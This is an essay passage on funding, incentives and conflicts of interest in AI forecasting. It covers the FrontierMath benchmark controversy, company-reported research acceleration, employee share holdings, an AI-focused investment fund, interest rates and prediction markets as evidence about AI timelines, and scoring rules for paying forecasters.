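
### The FrontierMath case

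Epoch's best-known contract shows how conditions can fail. It was for FrontierMath, a benchmark, or standard set of problems for comparing AI systems, in advanced mathematics. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise.

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and owns them. The contract required Epoch to get permission before publicly naming OpenAI as the sponsor. Epoch explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model the following month. For those first weeks, readers could not have known that an AI company had paid for the benchmark.

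More than 60 mathematicians worked on the problems, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Their confidentiality agreements required them to keep their work secret, and many assumed that only Epoch would use the problems. Epoch told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not systematically. Its contract allowed it to tell all of them this, though not to name OpenAI publicly. In June 2025 Epoch wrote that it had disclosed the funding only to contributors who explicitly asked.

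On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems in Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", without mentioning that OpenAI owned the problems or had seen the solutions.

Those facts came out only after a critical post on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open, particularly with the mathematicians. He also disclosed that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the material.

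Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI had 250 problems with their solutions and would receive another 50 without solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. The 50 reserved problems were not ready when OpenAI announced the score, so outsiders had to trust the company's report.

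Access could also have helped OpenAI without any training on the answers. A company with the problems can test many versions of a model on them and keep the best one. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions on 250 problems, and each version has a 20% chance of solving any problem. The best score will be about 24% through luck alone. If each version has only a 2% chance, the best score will be about 3.4%, so picking a lucky version could not by itself have produced 25.2%. Frequent testing might also have guided OpenAI to real improvements in mathematics, which its competitors could not have made in the same way.

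If a model had memorised the other 250 answers, its score would be much lower on the 50 reserved problems. But an unfair advantage of four points would be too small to distinguish from chance, because a model that truly solves a quarter of such problems will usually score anywhere between 13% and 37% on a set of 50.

The public version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a different version in December and may have let it use more computation on each problem, and the set of problems had since changed. The lower score is therefore a reason for caution about the December figure, but not evidence that OpenAI cheated.

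Epoch conceded in June 2025 that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models. It promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to give AI companies equal access, for example by publishing a benchmark or letting any company pay to use it. It also promised to tell all contributors, before they took part, who was paying, and to name the funders when it released a benchmark. The new ownership rule did not cover a harder set of FrontierMath problems. OpenAI had already commissioned that set and again had exclusive access to it.

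Most of the damage came from the contract, although the case is often described as a problem of money. Any donor that insisted on secrecy and obtained the answers would have caused much the same trouble. The funder's identity still mattered, because OpenAI's models were going to be tested on the questions, whereas a mathematics charity would have had little use for the answers.

### Results that a client would not want

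Epoch kept OpenAI as a client and in November 2026 published a result unflattering to OpenAI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

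The previous month's scores made the result more awkward. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had found that the two companies' previous models both scored 65%. By this measure, only Anthropic had improved, and by a large margin.

Epoch does not always favour Anthropic. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's earlier model two points ahead of Anthropic's on the general index and reported a record score in mathematics. Epoch's staff also graded work that could one day replace their own, which may be a more immediate conflict of interest than a contract with OpenAI.

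One unwelcome result is evidence against the idea that OpenAI's fees keep Epoch from publishing such results, but we can learn little from it about how often Epoch might soften a finding. Epoch could run this test without OpenAI's help because anyone can use the models. METR needed permission to study models inside the companies, and it avoided comparing them. Of the two, Epoch, which takes company money, published the more pointed comparison, probably because it needed less from the companies.

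### AI companies as forecasters

AI companies also publish their own evidence and forecasts. They know things about unreleased models that outsiders can't measure, but they profit when people hold some beliefs about AI progress and may suffer when people hold others.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

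A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on 18 November. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but, Udinmwen reports, failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

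These figures make it hard to say whether OpenAI has a research intern. An agent that fails at more than half of its two- to four-hour tasks might still finish some that take days, especially with a person directing it. Whether that meets the goal depends on how reliable an intern has to be, and the published definition doesn't specify a success rate. OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and measured whether it had met it. The 2028 date is also partly a plan, since OpenAI can spend more money to meet it.

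Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI estimated its agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did. OpenAI warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as these measures suggest. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and agents can do 46 of them instantly. People still need 54 hours, so the project goes 1.85 times as fast. If they also spend ten hours checking the agents' work, the speedup falls to about 1.56 times. Waiting for computers to finish experiments would reduce the gain further.

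Google DeepMind gave a more modest account in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed an unusually good score by one of its Gemini 4 models to more computing power and organisational investment.

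The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Conditions may have changed by then, or he may have meant faster releases rather than a faster rise in ability. But his remark is weaker evidence than the October report, because an executive can call something a major factor without giving a number that others could check.

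Anthropic's estimate falls between the other two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. All three could be right, since OpenAI's agents might finish nearly half of a certain kind of task while its overall research speeds up by much less, and DeepMind might have the same tools but be short of something else, such as computing power.

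AI companies have several reasons to make their progress sound fast. Investors will pay more for shares in a company that seems close to automating research, and ambitious researchers want to join it. Customers may sign longer contracts if they expect better models soon. Many people believe that even the companies' warnings about human extinction are a form of advertising, because they make the products seem powerful.

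Reporting slow progress has advantages too. A company that reports rapid self-improvement invites regulation, and may have to follow stricter rules under its own safety policy. Anthropic's February risk report is a useful example because it relied mainly on staff forecasts. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The survey's title linked it to "ASL-4", a level of ability at which Anthropic's policy calls for stronger safeguards.

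The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, all of them could have chosen it, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. But a 40% chance of automating entry-level research within three months would be alarming. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people give any percentage.

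Five employees first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that they had been considering a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed them hard, but warned that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. One of the five never directly gave the lower answer, yet Anthropic initially counted that person among those who did. METR noticed that a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see", which could have led people towards low estimates.

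None of this made Anthropic's conclusion wrong, and METR accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a risky field of research. The survey is still a reason for caution about company forecasts, because a company can bias an estimate through the wording of a question without anyone lying.

Companies also have more than one interest. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called AI an "alien mind" and hoped for a slowdown just as the company was announcing its progress. Investors might welcome the announcement and dislike the hope for a slowdown. A statement that would cost the company money if people acted on it deserves somewhat more trust, though a slowdown imposed on every company might also protect the leading one from competitors.

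### Careers and company shares

A research group can refuse money from AI companies and still employ people who hope to work at one. METR told donors in 2025 that it had to compete with those companies for researchers, and that its fundraising limited its recruiting as the companies' pay rose sharply. A researcher who might later apply to OpenAI has a reason to avoid offending it, even if METR receives no money from the company.

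People already move between these groups and the industry. Ozzie Gooen left QURI for Google DeepMind, and Holden Karnofsky went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, where his wife is president. Besiroglu and three other Epoch employees left to found Mechanize, a start-up that creates data for automating work. Epoch sees such departures as natural and says it may negotiate a fair price if former staff want to make money from work they did there.

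People who leave AI companies can bring inside knowledge to public forecasting, unless they have promised to keep quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said that it would not take back anyone's shares and released former staff from the agreements. A forecaster bound by such an agreement could still publish a date for advanced AI, but would risk breaking the agreement by predicting that a former employer would handle it badly.

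Shares affect current employees more directly. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, announced in late 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to work on Claude's character. A commenter asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares, arguing that someone who might conclude that further training was unsafe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the shares for the time being and give them up if his role or his view of the problem changed. He wanted money to donate, but acknowledged that he also wanted security, freedom in his later career and the means to help his family. He pointed out that refusing shares would not remove every bias, since an employee may also keep quiet to protect a salary.

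Another Anthropic employee thought the value of their own shares had almost no effect on their decisions. They believed that friends, colleagues and even living in Berkeley or San Francisco distorted people's judgement far more. A reader answered that people often don't notice what influences them, so never thinking about the money at work is weak evidence that it has no effect. Others replied that bias from social surroundings is no reason to accept bias from money.

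Promising to give the shares away does not end the conflict either. Suppose a relatively early Anthropic employee, who gets the three-to-one match, holds $10 million in shares and pledges half, the most the company will match. The employee keeps $5 million, and charities receive $20 million, including the match. If the employee supports a safety measure that lowers the company's value by 10%, they lose $500,000 and their chosen charities lose $2 million. Someone who cares mostly about those charities may find the charities' loss harder to accept.

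Owning shares can make a warning more persuasive inside a company. An employee who asks colleagues to delay a profitable model can point out that the delay will cost the employee money too. Outsiders cannot easily tell which statements help a company, so owning no shares is probably better for public forecasts and risk assessments.

Carlsmith also considered a general rule. A company could pay everyone in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash and keep their total pay equal to other employees'. If it instead expected safety staff to refuse shares without compensation, they would take a large pay cut, and some good researchers who care about both safety and money would choose to work on making models more capable.

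## The view that investors and traders should pay

On this view, investors and traders should pay for AI forecasts, because bad forecasters would then lose their customers and donors could spend their money elsewhere. Owning shares can bias a person's judgement about AI, but it also gives them a financial reason to be right. A donor who funds a bad timeline forecast loses only the grant and may not learn of the mistake for ten years, whereas an investor who trades on it can lose far more, sometimes within months.

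Investors can also afford to pay for forecasts. A fund with $10 billion in AI shares would recover the cost of a $1 million forecast if it raised the fund's return on those shares by 0.01 percentage points. Investors can buy research, trade on their own view of AI, or bet in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

### Research sold to investors

In 2025, Sequoia Capital Global Equities bought work from Epoch AI on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. If models keep improving as companies spend more on this kind of training, the companies will probably order more chips, but if the gains fade, chipmakers' shares could fall. Timeline forecasters also need to know whether the gains will last, so an investor may pay for work that a donor would otherwise have to fund.

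Investors have less reason to pay for research on other subjects. Few share prices depend on whether a safeguard would prevent an AI-assisted epidemic in 2032, or on how two governments could check each other's compliance with a treaty.

Investors and traders also have little reason to share what they learn. Epoch prefers projects it can publish, but it lists its work for Bridgewater's AIA Labs in 2025 and 2026 only as "consultations". Such work can help the public indirectly, through Epoch's profits and its staff's experience, without producing anything the public can read.

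Specialist firms spread their costs over many subscribers. SemiAnalysis, for example, tracks chips and data centres and sells its research to investors and technology companies. Subscribers can check a forecast of next quarter's chip shipments within months and cancel if it was poor, a discipline donors seldom impose.

Trading information loses value as more people get it. Suppose early news of a chip shortage is worth $10 million in trading profits to a fund that has it alone. If 200 funds receive it in the same minute, they will share at most $10 million, an average of $50,000 each, and probably less because each fund's trades will worsen the price for the others. The seller may therefore earn more from a few customers who pay a lot, and has no reason to tell the public until those customers have traded.

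### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner has been a grantmaker, a forecaster, an investor and a donor. He worked at the Future Fund and then at OpenAI. In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that companies would spend enormous sums on the chips and electricity to build it. He founded an investment fund of the same name that year and became a donor to Epoch in January 2025.

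The fund borrowed money to make larger bets on AI companies. When AI shares fell suddenly in July 2026, its banks issued margin calls, demanding more cash because its investments had lost value. The fund nearly collapsed and sold shares to Citadel, a larger investment firm. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that it sold a substantial portion of its public shares. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, which draws on CNBC, reports that it sold all of them. The CNBC account puts the fund's assets at about $10 billion after the crisis, down from a peak of $45 billion.

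The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, which implies a gain of about 440% by the end of June. An investor who put in $100 at the start of January would have had $188.50 at the end of September, while one who put in $100 at the start of July would have had $35.

The fund's latest regulatory filing, for 30 September, shows a much smaller public portfolio. Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, warns that the filing omits a great deal. Filings of this kind leave out private companies, which made up most of what the fund still owned after July. The five shareholdings that Hedgeweek lists total about $531 million, of which more than $440 million was in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October and a further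 11% in November. If the fund kept its whole stake, it lost about $275 million on that company, but we can't tell from the filing whether it did.

Anthropic's share offering in November turned the fund's largest private investment into a public one. Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund was now about 70% in public shares and had become more careful. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) quotes his summary: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never."

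The fund's gains and losses are both weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2027. The fund bet on companies that sell chips, power and computing, and those companies can do well for years even if AGI is decades away. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive by 2030 or after 2040. They might give such a fund a 60% chance of a very good half-year if AGI is near and 50% if it is not, because companies are building data centres in both cases. After such a half-year, they should raise their estimate of the chance that AGI is near from 50% to only 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

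Borrowing makes the results even harder to interpret. A fund that adds $200 of borrowed money to $100 of its own gains 30% when its shares rise by 10%, and loses 90% when they fall by 30%. Its bank would probably force it to sell before the loss grew that large. The fund would then miss any later recovery, so it could go bankrupt in 2026 even if its forecast about AI in 2027 was correct.

Aschenbrenner also gains if others adopt his view, since they may then buy the same shares as his fund. That doesn't make the essay insincere, and he wrote it before the fund had any investments. But anything he publishes about timelines now is partly about his own investments.

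### Interest rates as evidence about timelines

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for a price that depends more directly on transformative AI, and their argument won one of Open Philanthropy's two first prizes in 2023. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) explains why share prices are a poor guide. AI that makes the economy boom could raise profits, while AI that kills everyone would make shares worthless, so investors who thought both were possible might leave prices where they were. Even a boom could lower share prices if interest rates rose enough.

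Long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) should rise if people expect advanced AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save. When fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

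A standard formula for the real rate is r = ρ + δ + γg, where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, δ is zero, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that works as intended as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. If consumption grew by 30% a year and the other values stayed the same, the real rate would be 31%.

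Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tested the link between growth and real interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and with surveys of inflation expectations covering 89 countries. Higher real rates tended to come before higher growth. In their original essay, they noted that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating it.

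The formula also implies that bond prices are weak evidence about moderate probabilities. Take a bond that pays $1, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. At the normal real rate of 3%, it is worth 41 cents today. If transformative AI arrives in year 20 and growth then runs at 30%, it is worth only about 4 cents. Investors who were certain of this would demand a real rate of about 11.6%. If they gave it a 50% chance, the rate would be about 5.1%, and at a 10% chance it would be only 3.3%, barely above normal. A real rate of 3% is therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of transformative AI within 20 years, but poor evidence that they dismiss it.

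Some economists dispute even the direction of the effect. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of the goods people already have, an extra dollar will matter less to them later. But if it means a treatment for ageing that nobody can buy today, people might save more to afford it, which would push rates down.

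Rates could also fall because of who gets the gains. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which different people own different assets. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the model's safe interest rate drops almost to zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. This can happen when most of the new wealth goes to owners of risky assets, while buyers of safe bonds expect to do worse. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates rise because people compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, as wealth will determine how much AI labour each of them controls.

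The most direct test measures how bond yields change when companies release new AI models. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their expected AGI date earlier.

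Chow and colleagues' argument suggests there should have been a rise. In a simple model, the average fall means that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for good news about AI progress to do either. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors expect more growth but wealthy households save their gains, or in which AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. They cannot tell which explanation is correct.

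*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the release of 24 closed models and rose by about as much around the release of 23 open ones, so the average for all 47 was close to zero. The two kinds of model use similar technology, so investors may have been reacting to who would profit from each release, or the dates may have coincided with other news. Björkegren also found no clear difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that moved them later.

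Real rates have risen a good deal since the 2023 essay. Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was around 3% in August 2026, close to an 18-year high. Few investors can have expected transformative AI 18 years earlier, so a rate of 3% can be explained without such expectations.

Analysts disagree about what caused the rise in bond yields. A JPMorgan strategist thought investors might be expecting AI to make the economy more productive (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*), and Phillips (2026, *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*) also cited hopes of stronger growth. But AI can also raise rates by increasing borrowing, even if nobody expects it to be transformative. Robertson reports that large technology companies had sold almost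 $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for 2025, while governments were also borrowing heavily. According to the Minneapolis Fed (2026, *How is AI influencing interest rates?*), lower investment in housing was offsetting the pressure on rates from data centres for the time being.

Falls in AI shares offer a rough way to separate these explanations, but the results have been mixed. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that bond yields dropped during an AI scare in October despite unexpectedly high inflation. During another sell-off in early November, shorter-term yields fell, but the implied rate on a ten-year loan starting in ten years' time did not. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) takes this as evidence that government debt was keeping long-term rates high. Many forecasters expect AI's largest effects during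 the period that loan would cover, but one week of trading is limited evidence.

### Why prediction markets lack natural customers

Traders can bet on AGI directly in a prediction market, so nobody has to infer a date from bond prices. Mazlish, who co-wrote the interest-rate argument, is sceptical of this approach too. He and Nick Whitaker once hoped for markets on every important question, but in *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024) they argue that few people have a reason to trade in them.

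Savers stay away from prediction markets because one trader's gain is another's loss and the platform takes a fee, whereas shares tend to grow in value over time. Gamblers prefer bets that settle quickly. In March 2024, people had bet only £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a minor tennis match already in progress. That leaves "sharps", who try to profit from better analysis. They make money from other people's mistakes, and they prefer large markets because a 1% advantage in a $1 billion market is worth $10 million, twice as much as a 10% advantage in a $50 million market. If only sharps remain, each has to wonder why another expert is willing to take the opposite side.

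People who want insurance could be a fourth kind of customer. My Awesome Newsletter's *Response to "Why prediction markets aren't popular"* (2024) points out that weather derivatives, contracts whose value depends on conditions such as temperature, have the same drawbacks as prediction markets and still found buyers. A gas supplier loses money in a warm winter and will pay for a contract that makes up the loss. Similarly, a company whose business AI might destroy could buy contracts that pay if AGI arrives by 2036. Whitaker and Mazlish expect such a company to insure against a fall in share prices instead, because that covers a fall from any cause.

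Whitaker and Mazlish also wrongly expected prediction markets to stay small. When they wrote, only ten contracts on Kalshi had attracted more than $100,000. According to Burch (2026), in *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?*, Kalshi and Polymarket had millions of users by July 2026, and investors valued the companies in the tens of billions of dollars. But much of the trading is on the quick, trivial questions that Abramovitch complains about and that Whitaker and Mazlish would expect gamblers to like. The commentator Richard Hanania, who changed his mind after reading their essay, now thinks prediction markets will not transform the search for knowledge unless good forecasts bring prestige as well as money.

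### Contracts that take ten years to settle

A badly mispriced contract can still be a poor investment if it ties up money for years. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if AGI arrives within ten years, and a well-informed trader knows that the true chance is 30%. The contract is worth 30 cents on average when it settles, 50% more than it cost, which is a return of about 4.1% a year over ten years. A bond paying 5% would turn the same 20 cents into 32.6 cents with almost no risk, while the contract has a 70% chance of paying nothing. Five per cent is realistic, since ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.10% in mid-October 2026, according to Yardeni.

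A trader who knows that the true chance of AGI is 30% would buy the contract only if its price fell below 18.4 cents, the amount that would grow to 30 cents in a 5% bond. A price that was too high wouldn't attract many informed traders either. A bet against AGI has a 70% chance of paying $1, so it must cost less than 43 cents to beat the bond, which happens only when the original contract costs more than 57 cents. At any price between 18 and 57 cents, the trader does better to buy the bond, so nobody has much reason to correct the price.

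Platforms can reduce the problem by paying interest on traders' stakes. If a platform pays 5% interest whatever the outcome, the expected return on the 20-cent contract rises to almost 8% a year. Traders can also sell early. If the price rises to 30 cents after a year, the trader makes 50% without waiting for AGI. But that profit depends on other traders changing their minds rather than on whether the forecast is right.

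The most extreme outcomes are harder to trade on at any interest rate. A trader who correctly predicts that AI will kill everyone cannot collect the winnings. If AI makes everyone rich, an extra dollar will matter less to the winner. Traders would therefore pay less for a contract on either outcome than its probability justifies.

### Subsidies, insiders and missing reasons

A sponsor could attract informed traders by subsidising a market, for example by offering to trade at prices that lose money to them on average. Whitaker and Mazlish think attracting large trading firms would probably cost millions of dollars, because the subsidy has to reward many participants, whereas a client can hire a single team. Users would find it hard to share the cost because each could benefit without contributing. For long-range questions about AI, the subsidy would probably have to come from a donor or a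 government, though traders were supposed to replace these funders.

Traders with inside information need less encouragement to trade. An employee who knows when a company will release its next model can make money at little risk, and in 2024 Whitaker and Mazlish noted that prediction markets did not prohibit such trades. Björkegren describes a market on which week OpenAI would release GPT-5, in which the price began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the launch. Employees may have been trading, or outsiders may have noticed public hints.

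Insider trading can make a price more accurate, and outsiders who know that employees trade can learn things the company has not announced. But other traders lose money to the insiders and may leave, and an employee who has bet on a late release has a reason to delay it. Employees also know much more about next month's release than about AI in 2036, so their trades help least with the questions that donors now pay forecasters to answer.

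A price also comes without reasons. Whitaker and Mazlish observe that people who pay for forecasts often want to know how the chances would change if they acted differently, and why. If a contract on AGI by 2036 costs 30 cents, the price may be low because traders doubt that companies can get enough electricity, or because they expect governments to restrict development. An energy minister deciding whether to approve new power stations for data centres would need to know which, and could hire a team of forecasters and ask them.

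## Does paying for accuracy produce better forecasts?

Funders can pay forecasters a flat fee or pay them according to their accuracy. People who want clients and traders to pay for AI forecasting expect rewards for accuracy to produce better forecasts. Some evidence supports this for questions that settle within a year or two, although choosing good forecasters and combining their answers well seems to matter more than the size of the reward. For longer-range questions, funders can't calculate the reward until the outcome is known, which for a question about 2036 means waiting until then.

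### Paying by the score

The usual scoring rule is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. If a forecaster gives an event the probability q, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. A perfect forecast has a penalty of zero, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that an AI model will pass some test this year. If they answer 70%, the penalty is 0.09 if the model passes and 0.49 if it fails, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they answer 90%, the penalty is 0.01 if the model passes and 0.81 if it fails, so the expected penalty is 0.25. For any belief p and answer q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Answering honestly makes the second term zero, and the forecaster can change the first only by learning more.

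Paying forecasters by Brier score discourages dishonesty better than it rewards effort. Suppose a client pays $100 for a perfect forecast and deducts $1 for each 0.01 of penalty. A forecaster whose first guess is 60% could spend a day on research and arrive at 70%. If 70% is right, the day's work lowers the expected penalty by 0.01, which is worth $1. To make the day worth $400, the client would have to stake $40,000 on that one question. It is usually cheaper to pay for the day and use the scores to decide whom to hire again.

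### Why a single prize rewards exaggeration

In practice, few organisers pay forecasters according to their scores. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues observe in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that most organisers rank forecasters and reward only the best. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, coined the term "superforecaster" for its top 2% and paid for their travel to a conference. A single large prize attracts publicity and saves the organiser from making hundreds of small payments.

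But a forecaster who wants to finish first has a different aim from one who wants a low penalty. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. With a $10,000 prize, exaggerating raises their expected winnings from $2,000 to $8,000, even though it makes their forecast worse.

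Some forecasters in real contests choose the entry most likely to win a prize, even if it isn't their most accurate forecast. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a competition to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. He modelled both the games and the entries other contestants were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. An organiser who wanted good basketball forecasts would therefore have been paying partly for his study of the other contestants.

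Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always give people a strict reason to be honest. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning the prize. With two forecasters, each one's chance is 0.5 plus half the amount by which their score exceeds the other's. In the example above, the honest forecaster would expect to win 50.5% of the time, and answering 95% would lower this to 49.4%. But the worse forecaster wins nearly as often as the better one. When there are many unrelated questions, the organiser can hold a lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to get the prize.

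Adding questions does not solve the problem of dishonest answers in the same way in an ordinary contest. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) extends the earlier results to larger contests and finds that people can still answer dishonestly, though in some conditions they stay close to their real beliefs.

The harm from exaggerated forecasts depends on how the organiser uses them. An organiser who acts only on the winner's forecast may be relying on an exaggerated one. Averaging all the entries may avoid the problem, because a plain average of honest forecasts tends to be too cautious, and exaggeration can offset that. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which the average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than the average of honest ones, though they note that better ways of combining honest forecasts usually beat plain averages.

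### Experiments on money, markets and polls

*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004), the best-known comparison of real-money and play-money markets, covered 208 professional American football games on two websites. Traders on TradeSports bet their own money, while traders on NewsFutures used play money and competed for a place on a leaderboard. The two sets of prices were about equally accurate.

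Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggested that two effects had cancelled each other out. Real money may make people search harder for information. But play-money prices give more weight to people with good records, because traders can build up a large play-money balance only by having been right before, while anyone with a good salary can place a large real-money bet.

The result shows that a market can forecast well without cash, but it is weak evidence about AI. People chose which site to use, so the traders on each may have differed in ways other than the money. Football fans also follow the sport for pleasure and learn within days whether they were right, whereas few people would study the electricity supply of data centres just for a place on a leaderboard.

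In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 volunteers from the Good Judgment Project to either prediction markets or polls, in which people typed in probabilities. Random assignment makes their comparison of the two formats more reliable. The volunteers forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The researchers ranked traders by their earnings and poll members by their Brier scores.

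Market prices beat the plain average of the polls. The polls beat the market when their members worked in teams and the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected the average for being too cautious. The polls' advantage was largest in the early months of long questions, which is encouraging for AI forecasting. However, the experiment tested forecasting formats and ways of combining answers, and did not test whether people forecast better when their pay depends on accuracy.

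Both experiments needed events whose outcomes would soon be known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to questions about human survival because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. They favour reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the answers of another group of skilled forecasters. If each group expects the other to search for the truth, the best way to predict the other's answer is to search for the truth too.

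Karger had already tested the method with other colleagues in two studies. In the first, on questions with known answers, people rewarded for predicting another group's forecasts were about as accurate as people rewarded for accuracy. In the second, two teams of superforecasters separately estimated how various policies would change the number of deaths from COVID-19, and their estimates were similar.

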